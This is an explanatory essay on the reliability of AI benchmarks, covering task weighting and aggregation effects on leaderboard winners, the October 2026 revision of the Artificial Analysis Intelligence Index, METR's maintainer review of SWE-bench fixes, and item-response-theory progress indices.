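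Arora and Zhang argue that for many subjects nobody can build a new test set later. Any new collection has its own biases, as the new ImageNet images showed. For rare or one-time events, such as the movement of stock prices in a particular year, there is nothing more to collect. A researcher who has tried hundreds of trading rules on the same ten years of prices can't collect a second sample from that period.

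They therefore propose using the model itself to estimate how far reuse of the test set could have distorted its score. The method assumes a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created but has learned nothing since. They count the bits in the shortest description that would let this referee rebuild the model and get the same result. "Train with momentum 0.9" takes few bits because the referee already knows the technique. Batch normalisation, invented after ImageNet's test images were collected, needs a full explanation of about 100 bits. A description of *k* bits can specify at most 2^*k* models, so with high probability the test score of every one of them is within a constant times √(*k*/*N*) of its true value.

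ResNet-152, a network from 2015, took between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe, depending on how Arora and Zhang counted. It got 4.49% of ImageNet test images wrong when allowed five guesses each, and the method guarantees that its true error rate is at most 7.4% using the shorter count or 9.5% using the longer. This is far better than a worst-case bound that guarantees nothing, and it needs no new data. But the guarantee is too loose to establish that ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264, which had an error rate of 5.29% on the same test. Only new test images would help with a comparison this close.

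## How the choice of tasks, weights and settings picks the winner

More test questions can settle a close contest on a single task. They don't help when one model is better at some tasks and its rival at others, because the winner then depends on how somebody combines the scores. Suppose two models have taken a suite of three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Average rank | Geometric mean |
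|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 64 | 70 | 72.0 | 1.33 | 71.62 |
| Model B | 74 | 72 | 69 | 71.7 | 1.67 | 71.64 |

A has the higher mean, and it also has the better average rank because it comes first on two of the three tasks. B has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the product of its three scores), though only by 0.02 points. If the organiser drops the first task, B also has the higher ordinary mean, 70.5 to 67.

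People use each of these rules for sensible reasons. The geometric mean compares ratios, so B's 8-point lead on the second task, 12.5% above A's score, counts for more than A's 8-point lead on the first, 10.8% above B's. Dehghani and colleagues mention it as a way to stop tasks with a lot of room for improvement from dominating the average. But the winner can change when one uses error rates instead of accuracies. A's error rates of 18, 36 and 30 have a geometric mean of 26.9, compared with 28.3 for B's, so A is better again.

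Average rank doesn't reflect the size of a lead, so A's one-point lead on the third task counts as much as B's eight-point lead on the second. One variant sorts scores into buckets one point wide and gives models in the same bucket the same rank.

An organiser can also give the tasks different weights. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of task *i* and *d*ᵢ is A's lead on it, A's overall lead is

$$\sum_i w_i d_i = 8w_1 - 8w_2 + w_3$$

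Model A leads by a third of a point when the three tasks are weighted equally, but model B leads by half a point when the weights are 30%, 40% and 30%. Some choice of weights can always change the winner unless one model is ahead on every task.

### Four suites, rescored

Dehghani and colleagues call the effect of the tasks on the ranking *task selection bias*, and they looked for it in four existing suites.

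Dehghani and colleagues took the SuperGLUE task scores of 55 language models from an earlier study. The models included Transformers that differed in their internal details, larger redesigns of the Transformer, and some convolutional networks. For every combination of the eight tasks, they averaged each model's scores and listed the best one, three, five and ten models. The 70 ways to pick four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different lists of the top three or the top five.

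The count of 60 different top threes makes the rankings look less stable than they are. With 55 models there are 157,410 possible ordered top threes, and two lists count as different even if the only difference is that two neighbouring models have swapped places. The count of six winners doesn't show how evenly they shared the wins. It would be the same if one model won 65 times and five others won once each.

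The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) tests how well an image model adapts to new tasks from a few examples. It has 19 tasks: seven with ordinary photographs, four with specialised images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and eight about the structure of a scene, such as counting objects or judging distance. The researchers tested 32 models on all of them. They compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of models. If two rankings put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, then for *m* models without ties

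$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

The average correlation between the ranking on one task and the ranking on the whole suite was about 0.60. The 32 models form 496 pairs, and a typical task ranked about 397 of them in the same order as the full suite and about 99 in the opposite order. On some tasks the correlation was negative. The eight scene-structure tasks make up 42% of the full score, yet their correlation with it as a group was about 0.7. Each of the three task groups had a different winner.

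A model can win a benchmark by doing fairly well on every task without being best at any, as happened on Long Range Arena. Dehghani and colleagues compared eleven Transformer variants on five of its tasks. Four different models won the individual tasks, and the overall winner was in the top three on only one. The paper also reports the rankings with one task left out, for four of the five tasks. The overall winner stayed first in two of these rankings, and two other models each won one of the rest.

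The fourth suite, RL Unplugged, tests reinforcement learning from recorded play, where the program never tries out its own moves. The researchers chose it because results there vary less between random seeds, which makes the effect of the tasks easier to see. They compared seven learning methods on 46 Atari games and nine tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. The correlation between a single task's ranking and the overall ranking averaged about 0.49 for the games and 0.54 for the control tasks. In both cases, a typical task put about 16 of the 21 pairs of methods in the same order as the overall ranking.

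In the games, the choice between a mean and a median matters too, and the two ranked the seven methods differently. Researchers usually express an Atari score relative to a human player's, so that 1 means human level. On a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude higher than people do. A program that scored 100 on one game and 1 on the other 45 would have a mean above 3, as if it were three times as good as a person. The median avoids this, but a program could improve a great deal on its worst 20 games without changing its median.

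### Whether subsets are a fair test

The experiments use parts of suites to represent other suites that people might have built. But half of SuperGLUE covers fewer skills than the full suite, and chance affects its scores more, so it isn't an equally reasonable alternative. Comparing complete suites that different people built for the same purpose would be fairer. ImageNot comes closest to this, and the network designs kept their order there.

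Subsets could also understate how much the choice of tasks matters, because every subset of SuperGLUE draws on the same eight tasks, which one team selected partly because BERT did poorly on them. Another team's suite could differ much more. The results from leaving out one task of Long Range Arena are harder to dismiss, since the remaining four-fifths is nearly the same test as the whole.

Models with close scores also swap places because of noise. If one of four tasks has only 150 questions, a score near 80% on it has a standard error of 3.3 points, which adds about 0.8 points of error to the four-task average. That is enough to often reverse the order of two models half a point apart. The counts of different winners don't account for this noise, and even 55 equally good models would produce several winners.

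Redrawing the questions within each task, while keeping all the tasks, could separate the two effects, much as Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If redrawing the questions produced five different winners, the six from changing the tasks would be unremarkable. VTAB is less open to this objection. Its 32 models differed in design, size and training data, so many of the gaps between them were probably large, and small chance errors would rarely produce a negative correlation. In Klüttermann and colleagues' study of anomaly detectors, datasets mattered far more than seeds.

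The choice of tasks changes which of several good models comes first, and the effect is large on varied suites. The four experiments provide little evidence about whether it could put a bad method first. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

### Tasks as voters

Voting theory explains why a better formula can't solve the problem. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the models. Suppose one task ranks three models X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and another Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y on two tasks out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no model wins a majority vote against both of the others.

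In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result. He considered rules that turn any possible set of rankings into one overall ranking, and asked for three modest properties:

- If every voter ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter determines the result regardless of the others.

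With three or more candidates, no rule has all of these properties.

When models are ordered by average rank, adding other models can change which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose we add two weak models to the opening example, C with scores of 60, 68 and 60, and D with 58, 66 and 59. Both fall between A and B on the second task, so A drops from second to fourth there. A's average rank is now 2.0 and B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model was retested. A company that wanted B to win could enter C and D itself.

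The ordinary mean doesn't have this weakness, because A's mean is the same whichever other models are tested. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, and a mean also uses the size of each score. But the organiser has to assume that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on any other. Suppose the second task consists of true-or-false questions. Guessing earns 50%, so the organiser might reasonably rescale the task so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper 100. A's 64 becomes 28, B's 72 becomes 44, and B now has the higher mean, 62.3 to 60.

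Tasks can also overlap. Two of VTAB's scene tasks, counting objects and judging distance, use the same images, so those images get double weight. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the ranking on the distance task correlates negatively with the overall ranking, which makes the extra weight more harmful. One remedy is to average within each group of tasks and then across the groups. In VTAB, that would raise the weight of each medical or satellite task from 5.3% to 8.3%. Whether this is fairer depends on how much someone cares about those images compared with ordinary photographs.

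Some ratings depend by design on which other models are included. Artificial Analysis compares models' outputs in pairs on two of its office-work tests and calculates ratings from the results, as in chess. In September 2026 it adjusted the scale of these ratings to make them more stable as it adds new models.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the rankings differ from task to task, and how sensitive its final ranking is to changes that should not matter. The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive to such changes.

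The formula for the weighted lead shows why we should expect this. If all the tasks rank the models in the same order, every *d*ᵢ has the same sign and the weights can't change the winner. The more the signs differ, the more the winner depends on the weights. This is awkward because people build suites to cover different skills. Eight nearly identical tasks would give a very stable ranking but tell a reader little more than one of them would. An unstable ranking may therefore mean that the models are good at different things and the suite is broad enough to show it, rather than that the suite is bad.

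### The new index of October 2026

A change to Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index shows how much the choice of tasks, weights and settings can affect a leaderboard that companies quote in their product announcements. On 23 October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 and came fourth on the previous version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

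The following Tuesday Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scored 46, while GPT-6 Astra had 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Kimi had fallen to ninth, according to Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. (One of the five lost places may be due to a new rival. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered the list in first place, with 59, the day before Pearl's article appeared.)

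The change also widened a gap that people cite in policy arguments, between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. It grew from 3 points to 12. Both figures count Kimi as open, although Moonshot did not plan to release its weights until 4 November. Without Kimi, the gap was 12 points on the old version and 26 on the new one, where the best models with released weights scored 32. A reader could therefore have seen gaps of 3, 12 and 26 points within a week.

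Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two, and replaced or revised three others. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now have 60% of the weight, up from 40% in September. The company published enough scores to show where most of Kimi's 12-point deficit comes from. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports Kimi's score on FrontierCode 2.0, a new test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change.

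| Test | Weight | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | no | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | no | 68% | 37% | 3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.08 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | yes | 61% | 45% | 1.60 |

These four tests add up to about 11.5 points, so the other five, which have half the weight, must nearly cancel out. Kimi had the highest score on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%.

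One explanation for the fall is that Moonshot had tuned its model to public questions. Pearl describes this practice, called "benchmaxxing", as preparing a model with old test questions available online. The coding results fit this explanation. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are public, but was 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, whose tasks are private. However, the two tests also grade differently, and Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked above Kimi on the index, scored only 25.7% on FrontierCode.

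The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. Kimi was furthest behind on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which together account for 6.9 of the 11.5 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, lists neither test as private. Terminal-Bench-Science is new, so developers had little time to prepare for it. But HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions had been online for well over a year, so a model tuned to public questions should have done well on it. Kimi's predecessor had also done well on a private test, a set of long office projects called AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second there in July, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Claude Fable 5.

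The other explanation is that the new index rewards skills Moonshot had not concentrated on. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to Chinese laboratories and thought they had not made mathematics and science a priority. The two science tests account for 5.4 of the 11.5 points, and HLE-Diamond, with its academic questions, for another 3.1. This explanation accounts for more of the gap than tuning does, though not for the FrontierCode part, and both explanations could be true.

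Part of the change also comes from the scale rather than from Kimi, because a point on version 5 is not the same size as a point on the old version. Many models can run at several levels of effort, meaning how much reasoning they do before answering. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort grew from 20 points on the old index to 29 on the new one, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. If version 5 spreads all models out by a factor of 1.5 to 2, a 3-point gap would become 4.5 to 6 points with no change in the models' relative ability.

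Harder questions cause some of this spread. The full physics test has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi by 27 points on the remaining 40. If both models would solve the other 30, the lead on all 70 would be only about 15 points. Removing the easy problems didn't change the order, but it nearly doubled the physics test's influence on the gap.

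Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, instead measures the gap by how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Days are easier to interpret than points, and stretching the scale doesn't affect them, but they still depend on which tests produced the scores.

Data that could distinguish tuning from a shift in skills probably exist. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, included some public questions until Artificial Analysis removed them for version 5. If Moonshot tuned its model to public questions, Kimi should beat rivals by more on those than on private questions of the same difficulty. If the problem is science, Kimi should be behind on both public and private science questions but still do well on private questions about other subjects. Artificial Analysis could also score all the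 models on the old tests with the new weights and on the new tests with the old weights, which would show how much of the fall comes from the weights alone.

The new index was also not a reaction to Kimi, since Artificial Analysis had already said in early September that it had been building version 5 for months and would further raise the share of private tests. But anyone who builds an index has to make such choices with little guidance. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for building meaningful tests at the frontier.

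### First place on version 5

Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point overall, and that lead depended on the weights far more than Kimi's deficit did. Opus leads by 4 points on HLE-Diamond, and Astra leads by 11 on the physics test. Moving HLE-Diamond's 10% of the weight to physics would shift the comparison by 1.5 points towards Astra, probably enough to put it first. The estimate is rough because Astra's physics score comes from a slightly lower effort setting than its overall score, and the overall scores are rounded. Either set of weights is defensible. Artificial Analysis stresses that no model leads on all nine tests. Opus leads on three, Astra on two, and four other models on one each.

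The weights also determine how much each question counts. The physics test has 40 problems and 10% of the weight, so each problem is worth 0.25 points on the index. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and 15% of the weight, so each is worth 0.005 points. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and each counts as much as 43 AA-Omniscience questions.

This makes the index noisier than you would expect from its more than 5,000 questions. By the ordinary formula, the four small science and coding tests alone give a model's index score a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. Artificial Analysis runs each of these tests three or five times, which removes only part of this error. So chance can explain the one-point lead between the top two models, but not the 12-point gap between them and Kimi.

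### The same task with different settings

Two teams can use the same tasks and still get different winners if they run or score the tasks differently. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games that hundreds of papers have used to compare reinforcement-learning methods.

Some papers end a training session only when the game is over. Others, for some of the games, end it as soon as the program loses a life, which teaches it directly that losing a life is bad. Papers also differ in how often the program chooses a move and how often they measure its score. Some use the same settings for all the games, while others tune them for each game.

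Even the number of games varies, with 49 in some papers and 57 in others. With 49 games, the median is the 25th-highest score. If a program does very badly on the eight extra games, its median over all 57 is the 29th-highest score from the original 49, so it would look worse even though it plays those 49 games exactly as before.

The games are also completely predictable, so a program can get a good score by memorising a sequence of moves. Researchers have added randomness to prevent this, but in different ways, and a program that does well with one kind may do badly with another. In 2018 Machado and colleagues proposed common rules for these choices.

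In research on recommender systems, the choice of metric can reverse a result. Suppose the organiser hides one film that each of 100 users liked, and two systems each suggest ten films per user. The first puts the hidden film at the top of the list for 40 users and misses it for the other 60. The second finds it for 60 users but always puts it in tenth place. *Recall* in the top ten is the share of hidden films that appear in the lists, so the second system wins by 60% to 40%. *NDCG* gives more credit for a higher place. A film in place *r* earns

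$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

which is 1 for first place and 0.29 for tenth. The first system now scores 0.40 and the second 0.17. Someone with a short list on a phone screen should prefer the first system, and someone who passes the ten films to another program for a final choice should prefer the second. Published papers have used both metrics, which led to the reversal that Dehghani and colleagues report.

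Researchers also choose the test data in different ways. Some hide ratings picked at random, and others hide the most recent ones. A random split lets a system learn from what people did after the events it has to predict, which no real service could do. For example, the system can learn that a film later became popular. Recorded clicks come from users who saw another system's suggestions, so a new system gets no credit for recommending a film that the old one never showed.

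The choice of human judges is another setting. For tasks such as writing, Dehghani and colleagues cite studies in which models' results depended on who rated the texts.

A comparison of language models depends on the prompt, the rule for finding the answer in the model's reply, the program that connects the model to its tools, and the effort setting. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected format can lose the point. Grading software can also mark a correct answer wrong for reasons unrelated to its content. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the software for one of its programming tests so that it would no longer count slow but correct code as a failure.

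Artificial Analysis runs several of its tests in its own agent program, called Stirrup. Using the same program for every model removes one difference between them, but that program may suit some models better than others, particularly if developers have trained their models to work with their own agent software. CAIS found gaps of 4 to 25 points between two set-ups on SWE-Bench Pro, which shows that the program can matter more than the model.

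The effort setting changes scores more on version 5 than on the old index. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, one point below the maximum-effort score of Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company. Leaderboards usually show each model at its best setting, which makes sense for finding out what it can do. But a task costs $10.04 on average with Opus at maximum effort and $0.98 at low effort, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at maximum effort for $1.27. A company spending about a dollar on each task would get a score some 20 points higher from Sol than from Opus.

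## From a leaderboard position to a claim of progress

A company choosing a model at a given price needs to know only which one does its own tasks better. People also use leaderboards to support much larger claims. Suppose a new model takes first place on SWE-bench Verified, and a news report concludes that AI has made progress in software engineering. That conclusion rests on five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

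| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model solved the share of tasks that the leaderboard shows | Audited tests, no leaked fixes and the same set-up for every model |
| Its lead is not luck | A paired comparison with a confidence interval, and the number of versions the developer tried |
| It is better at fixing reported bugs, not only these 500 | Scores on new bugs, from the same projects and from others |
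| It is better at software engineering | A definition of software engineering, and tests of the parts that bug-fixing leaves out |
| The improvement matters to people who maintain software | Results from use, such as whether maintainers accept the model's work |

Audits and error bars can establish that a score is accurate and a lead is real, but they can't support the other claims in the chain. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones above it, should be only about 33% sure of all five. Direct evidence from use can replace most of the chain. A company that has two models fix its own bugs for a month and counts the fixes its engineers keep doesn't need SWE-bench Verified to compare them.

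### Tasks of the same kind

A lead on one dataset has *external validity* if it carries over to others. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers on evaluation problems across machine learning. It distinguishes a *task*, a job described in words, from a *learning problem*, one dataset with one metric. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are three learning problems for the task of classifying images.

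Progress on one learning problem may carry over fully to another, carry over at first and then level off, or not carry over at all. Image classifiers provide examples of each. Gains on ImageNet carried over to CIFAR-10, while gains on ImageNet's old labels carried over less and less to a more careful set of labels. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, models with higher ImageNet scores did not tend to do better, although training on ImageNet first did help. Liao and colleagues expect more to carry over between similar learning problems, but add that these relationships are not yet well understood.

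A model can also score highly by using a clue that exists only in the dataset. Researchers trained classifiers to find collapsed lungs in X-rays, but the classifiers did badly on newly diagnosed patients. Most of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for the condition, and the classifiers had learned to spot drains. When researchers filtered out those images, performance fell by more than 20% on the clinically relevant cases, which are patients who have no drain yet.

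If every classifier relies on chest drains, the test ranks them by how well they spot drains, which may not match how well they spot collapsed lungs. Rankings held up on the new ImageNet and MNIST images, but those images contained the same kind of information as the old ones. X-rays without drains lack the cue that such classifiers rely on.

Individual papers rarely test on enough datasets to check for this. Liao and colleagues randomly sampled papers from four major conferences between 2016 and 2021. The 103 papers that used benchmarks tested on 4.1 datasets on average, and more than 65% used three or fewer.

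### The ability in the name

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability that people say it measures. Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure an ability as broad as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

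ImageNet takes its categories from 12 branches of WordNet, a database of English words, and they range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but its tasks don't come from a theory of what understanding language involves. It doesn't test pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words), and its tasks mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world.

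These labels matter when they appear in product announcements. In January 2021, Microsoft wrote that its DeBERTa model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE "marks an important milestone toward general AI". Scores on eight language tasks, several of them chosen because BERT did poorly on them, can't support that claim.

A benchmark that covers only some tasks can still be a useful measure of general ability, just as an exam is useful if people who do well on it also do well on the rest of the subject. Raji and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that current benchmarking offers no meaningful measure of general ability. Researchers can check a benchmark by seeing whether its ranking of models predicts their ranking on tasks outside it. If the models that lead on GLUE also lead on tests of pragmatics, the name "General Language Understanding Evaluation" is partly justified.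 Raji and colleagues do show that a score can't define general ability, and that anyone who uses such a broad name should report this check.

The first step from a leaderboard position to a claim of progress is to establish what the benchmark measures, and many benchmark creators haven't done this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they were measuring or none at all. For a little under half, the creators gave no argument or evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, offers a way to examine a benchmark question by question to find out which abilities it measures.

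Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for narrow, well-defined tasks. For broader abilities, they recommend other methods, such as systematic test suites and closely analyzing a model's errors.

### Whether anyone would use the work

A fairly clear standard for a bug fix's usefulness is whether the project's maintainers would merge it. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applied this standard to SWE-bench Verified.

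METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models, covering 95 tasks, and 47 of the original human fixes. Without being told which were which, they decided whether to merge each fix or request changes. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the fixes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

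The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

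METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged fixes for about 21%. The adjustment raises the 21% to just over 30%. The 68% used in the adjustment comes from only 47 human fixes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. If the true figure is anywhere from 55% to 81%, the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate is still about 18 to 30 points.

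Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests can't detect. These flaws also affect comparisons between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only 63, and most of its improvement over Claude 4 Opus was in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61 but wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models, so a leaderboard based on maintainers' decisions might have ranked it lower.

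METR gives several reasons for caution about the result. The models had one attempt each, while human developers get feedback and revise, so the models might have written acceptable fixes given the same chance. Better prompting might resolve many of the style complaints. The study covers part of one benchmark with one agent program, and newer models than Claude 4.5 Sonnet might do better. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but warns against forecasting AI's effects from benchmark scores alone.

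METR also counted every fix that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this assumption, its maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 tasks and found a valid fix for only one task. OpenAI's audit of tasks that a strong model kept failing found many more tests that reject valid fixes, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

The evidence on progress is weaker. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn the difference is reversed. The acceptance rate would also rise more slowly in points if maintainers always rejected the same share of passing fixes. If they always reject half, a rise in the test score from 40% to 60% means a rise in accepted fixes from 20% to 30%, and both have grown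 by half. In that case, the test score overstates how many usable fixes a model writes, but not how fast that number is growing proportionally.

In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. The merge study makes that result a little less surprising.

Benchmark makers can build a stricter standard into the test, as FrontierCode 2.0 does. According to Artificial Analysis, an attempt at any of its 132 tasks scores 0 if it fails a single essential check.

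### Better than a rival, or better than before

A leaderboard can be good evidence that models have improved but poor evidence that the top model is the best available. Rival models usually have close scores, so noise, selection and the way a suite weights its tasks can decide which comes first. Models released a year apart often have scores so different that these factors matter little. But the test answers may have leaked in the meantime, and the later model may have had better tools or a larger budget, which can also distort the comparison.

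The Remote Labor Index illustrates both claims. It consists of real paid freelance projects, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

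Chance can't explain the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. Even if the index had only 50 projects, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.025 \times 0.975 + 0.413 \times 0.587}{50}} \approx 0.073$$

or 7.3 points, and the gain of 38.8 points is more than five times that. Reporting the best of many attempts doesn't explain it either. If agents still had a 2.5% chance on each project, the luckiest of a million agents would complete about nine projects out of 50, and a score of 41.3% means more than 20. The same table leaves open whether Opus 5.5 or Astra is better at this work.

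Other explanations are harder to rule out:

- **Tools and budget.** The two scores come from different documents a year apart. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, and an agent from 2025 might have scored more than 2.5% with the software and computing budget of 2026.
- **The judges.** Someone has to decide whether a result is as good as a professional's, and that standard could drift. Having the same people judge old and new results together would settle this.
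- **Preparation.** Developers may have trained their models on similar projects, or material from the index may have leaked.

None of these looks big enough to account for most of the gain. The largest gap CAIS found between agent set-ups on SWE-Bench Pro was 25 points, well short of 38.8. A leak at one company wouldn't raise the scores of another company's models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far above 2.5%.

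A sixteenfold increase in the score doesn't mean that agents became 16 times as capable, though, because each project is pass or fail. If the agents of 2025 often fell just short of a professional's standard, a modest improvement would have turned many failures into passes. Freelance projects are also only one kind of remote work, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

### When the old test is gone

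Most comparisons over several years are also difficult because the early and late models were not scored on the same benchmark. The 2018 systems on GLUE have no FrontierCode scores, and nobody reports GLUE scores for current models. Updating an index creates the same gap. Globaia, a website with a chart of AI progress since 2023, used Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index until November 2026, then had to switch because version 5 of the index included new scores for only the newest models.

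Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The company describes the Progress Index as a scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. Its *AI Trends* page uses the Progress Index to chart change over time and the Intelligence Index to compare leading models.

The Progress Index uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The launch announcement doesn't explain how the company applied it. Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index uses the same theory, has published its method in detail. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score is

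$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Models that took both an old and a new test provide the link. Suppose an early model scored 30% on the old test. A middle model scored 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one, and a recent model took only the new test and scored 60%. Turning the formula around, a score *s* puts a model

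$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

points above the difficulty of the test. If both slopes are 0.1, the early model is 8.5 points below the difficulty of the old test and the middle model 13.9 points above it, so they are about 22 points apart. On the new test the middle model is 13.9 points below the difficulty and the recent model 4.1 above it, a gap of about 18. The recent model is therefore about 40 points ahead of the early one, although they have no test in common.

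The result depends heavily on the middle model. If it had seen leaked answers and would otherwise have scored 70% on the old test, its lead over the early model is only 17 points. The recent model's lead over the early model also shrinks by five points, even though its own score was sound. The slopes matter as much. If the new test has a slope of 0.2, the second gap is 9 points instead of 18. A real index has many linking models, so one bad score distorts the result less and the slopes can be estimated from the data.

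Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and without assuming that newer models or models with more computing power are better. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that capability and difficulty are defined through each other: a capable model is one that does well on hard benchmarks, and a hard benchmark is one on which capable models do badly. These definitions are circular, but the values can still be solved for, like two unknowns in a pair of equations, provided that enough models were tested on more than one benchmark.

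Epoch AI's scale arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What a common scale assumes

Ranking models on a single scale assumes that one general ability explains most of the differences in their scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* avoids this assumption by scoring models separately on each dimension. It reports steady improvement on all the dimensions it could observe. However, its tests are text-only and have no questions above the fifth level of difficulty,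 which makes the estimates for the best models less reliable.

The method also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. Contamination breaks this assumption because a leaked test is easier for later models, so the fit overestimates their ability. Developers reported many of the scores on older tests such as MMLU and SuperGLUE, so differences in set-up and selective reporting also affect the index through the tests that link it to earlier results.

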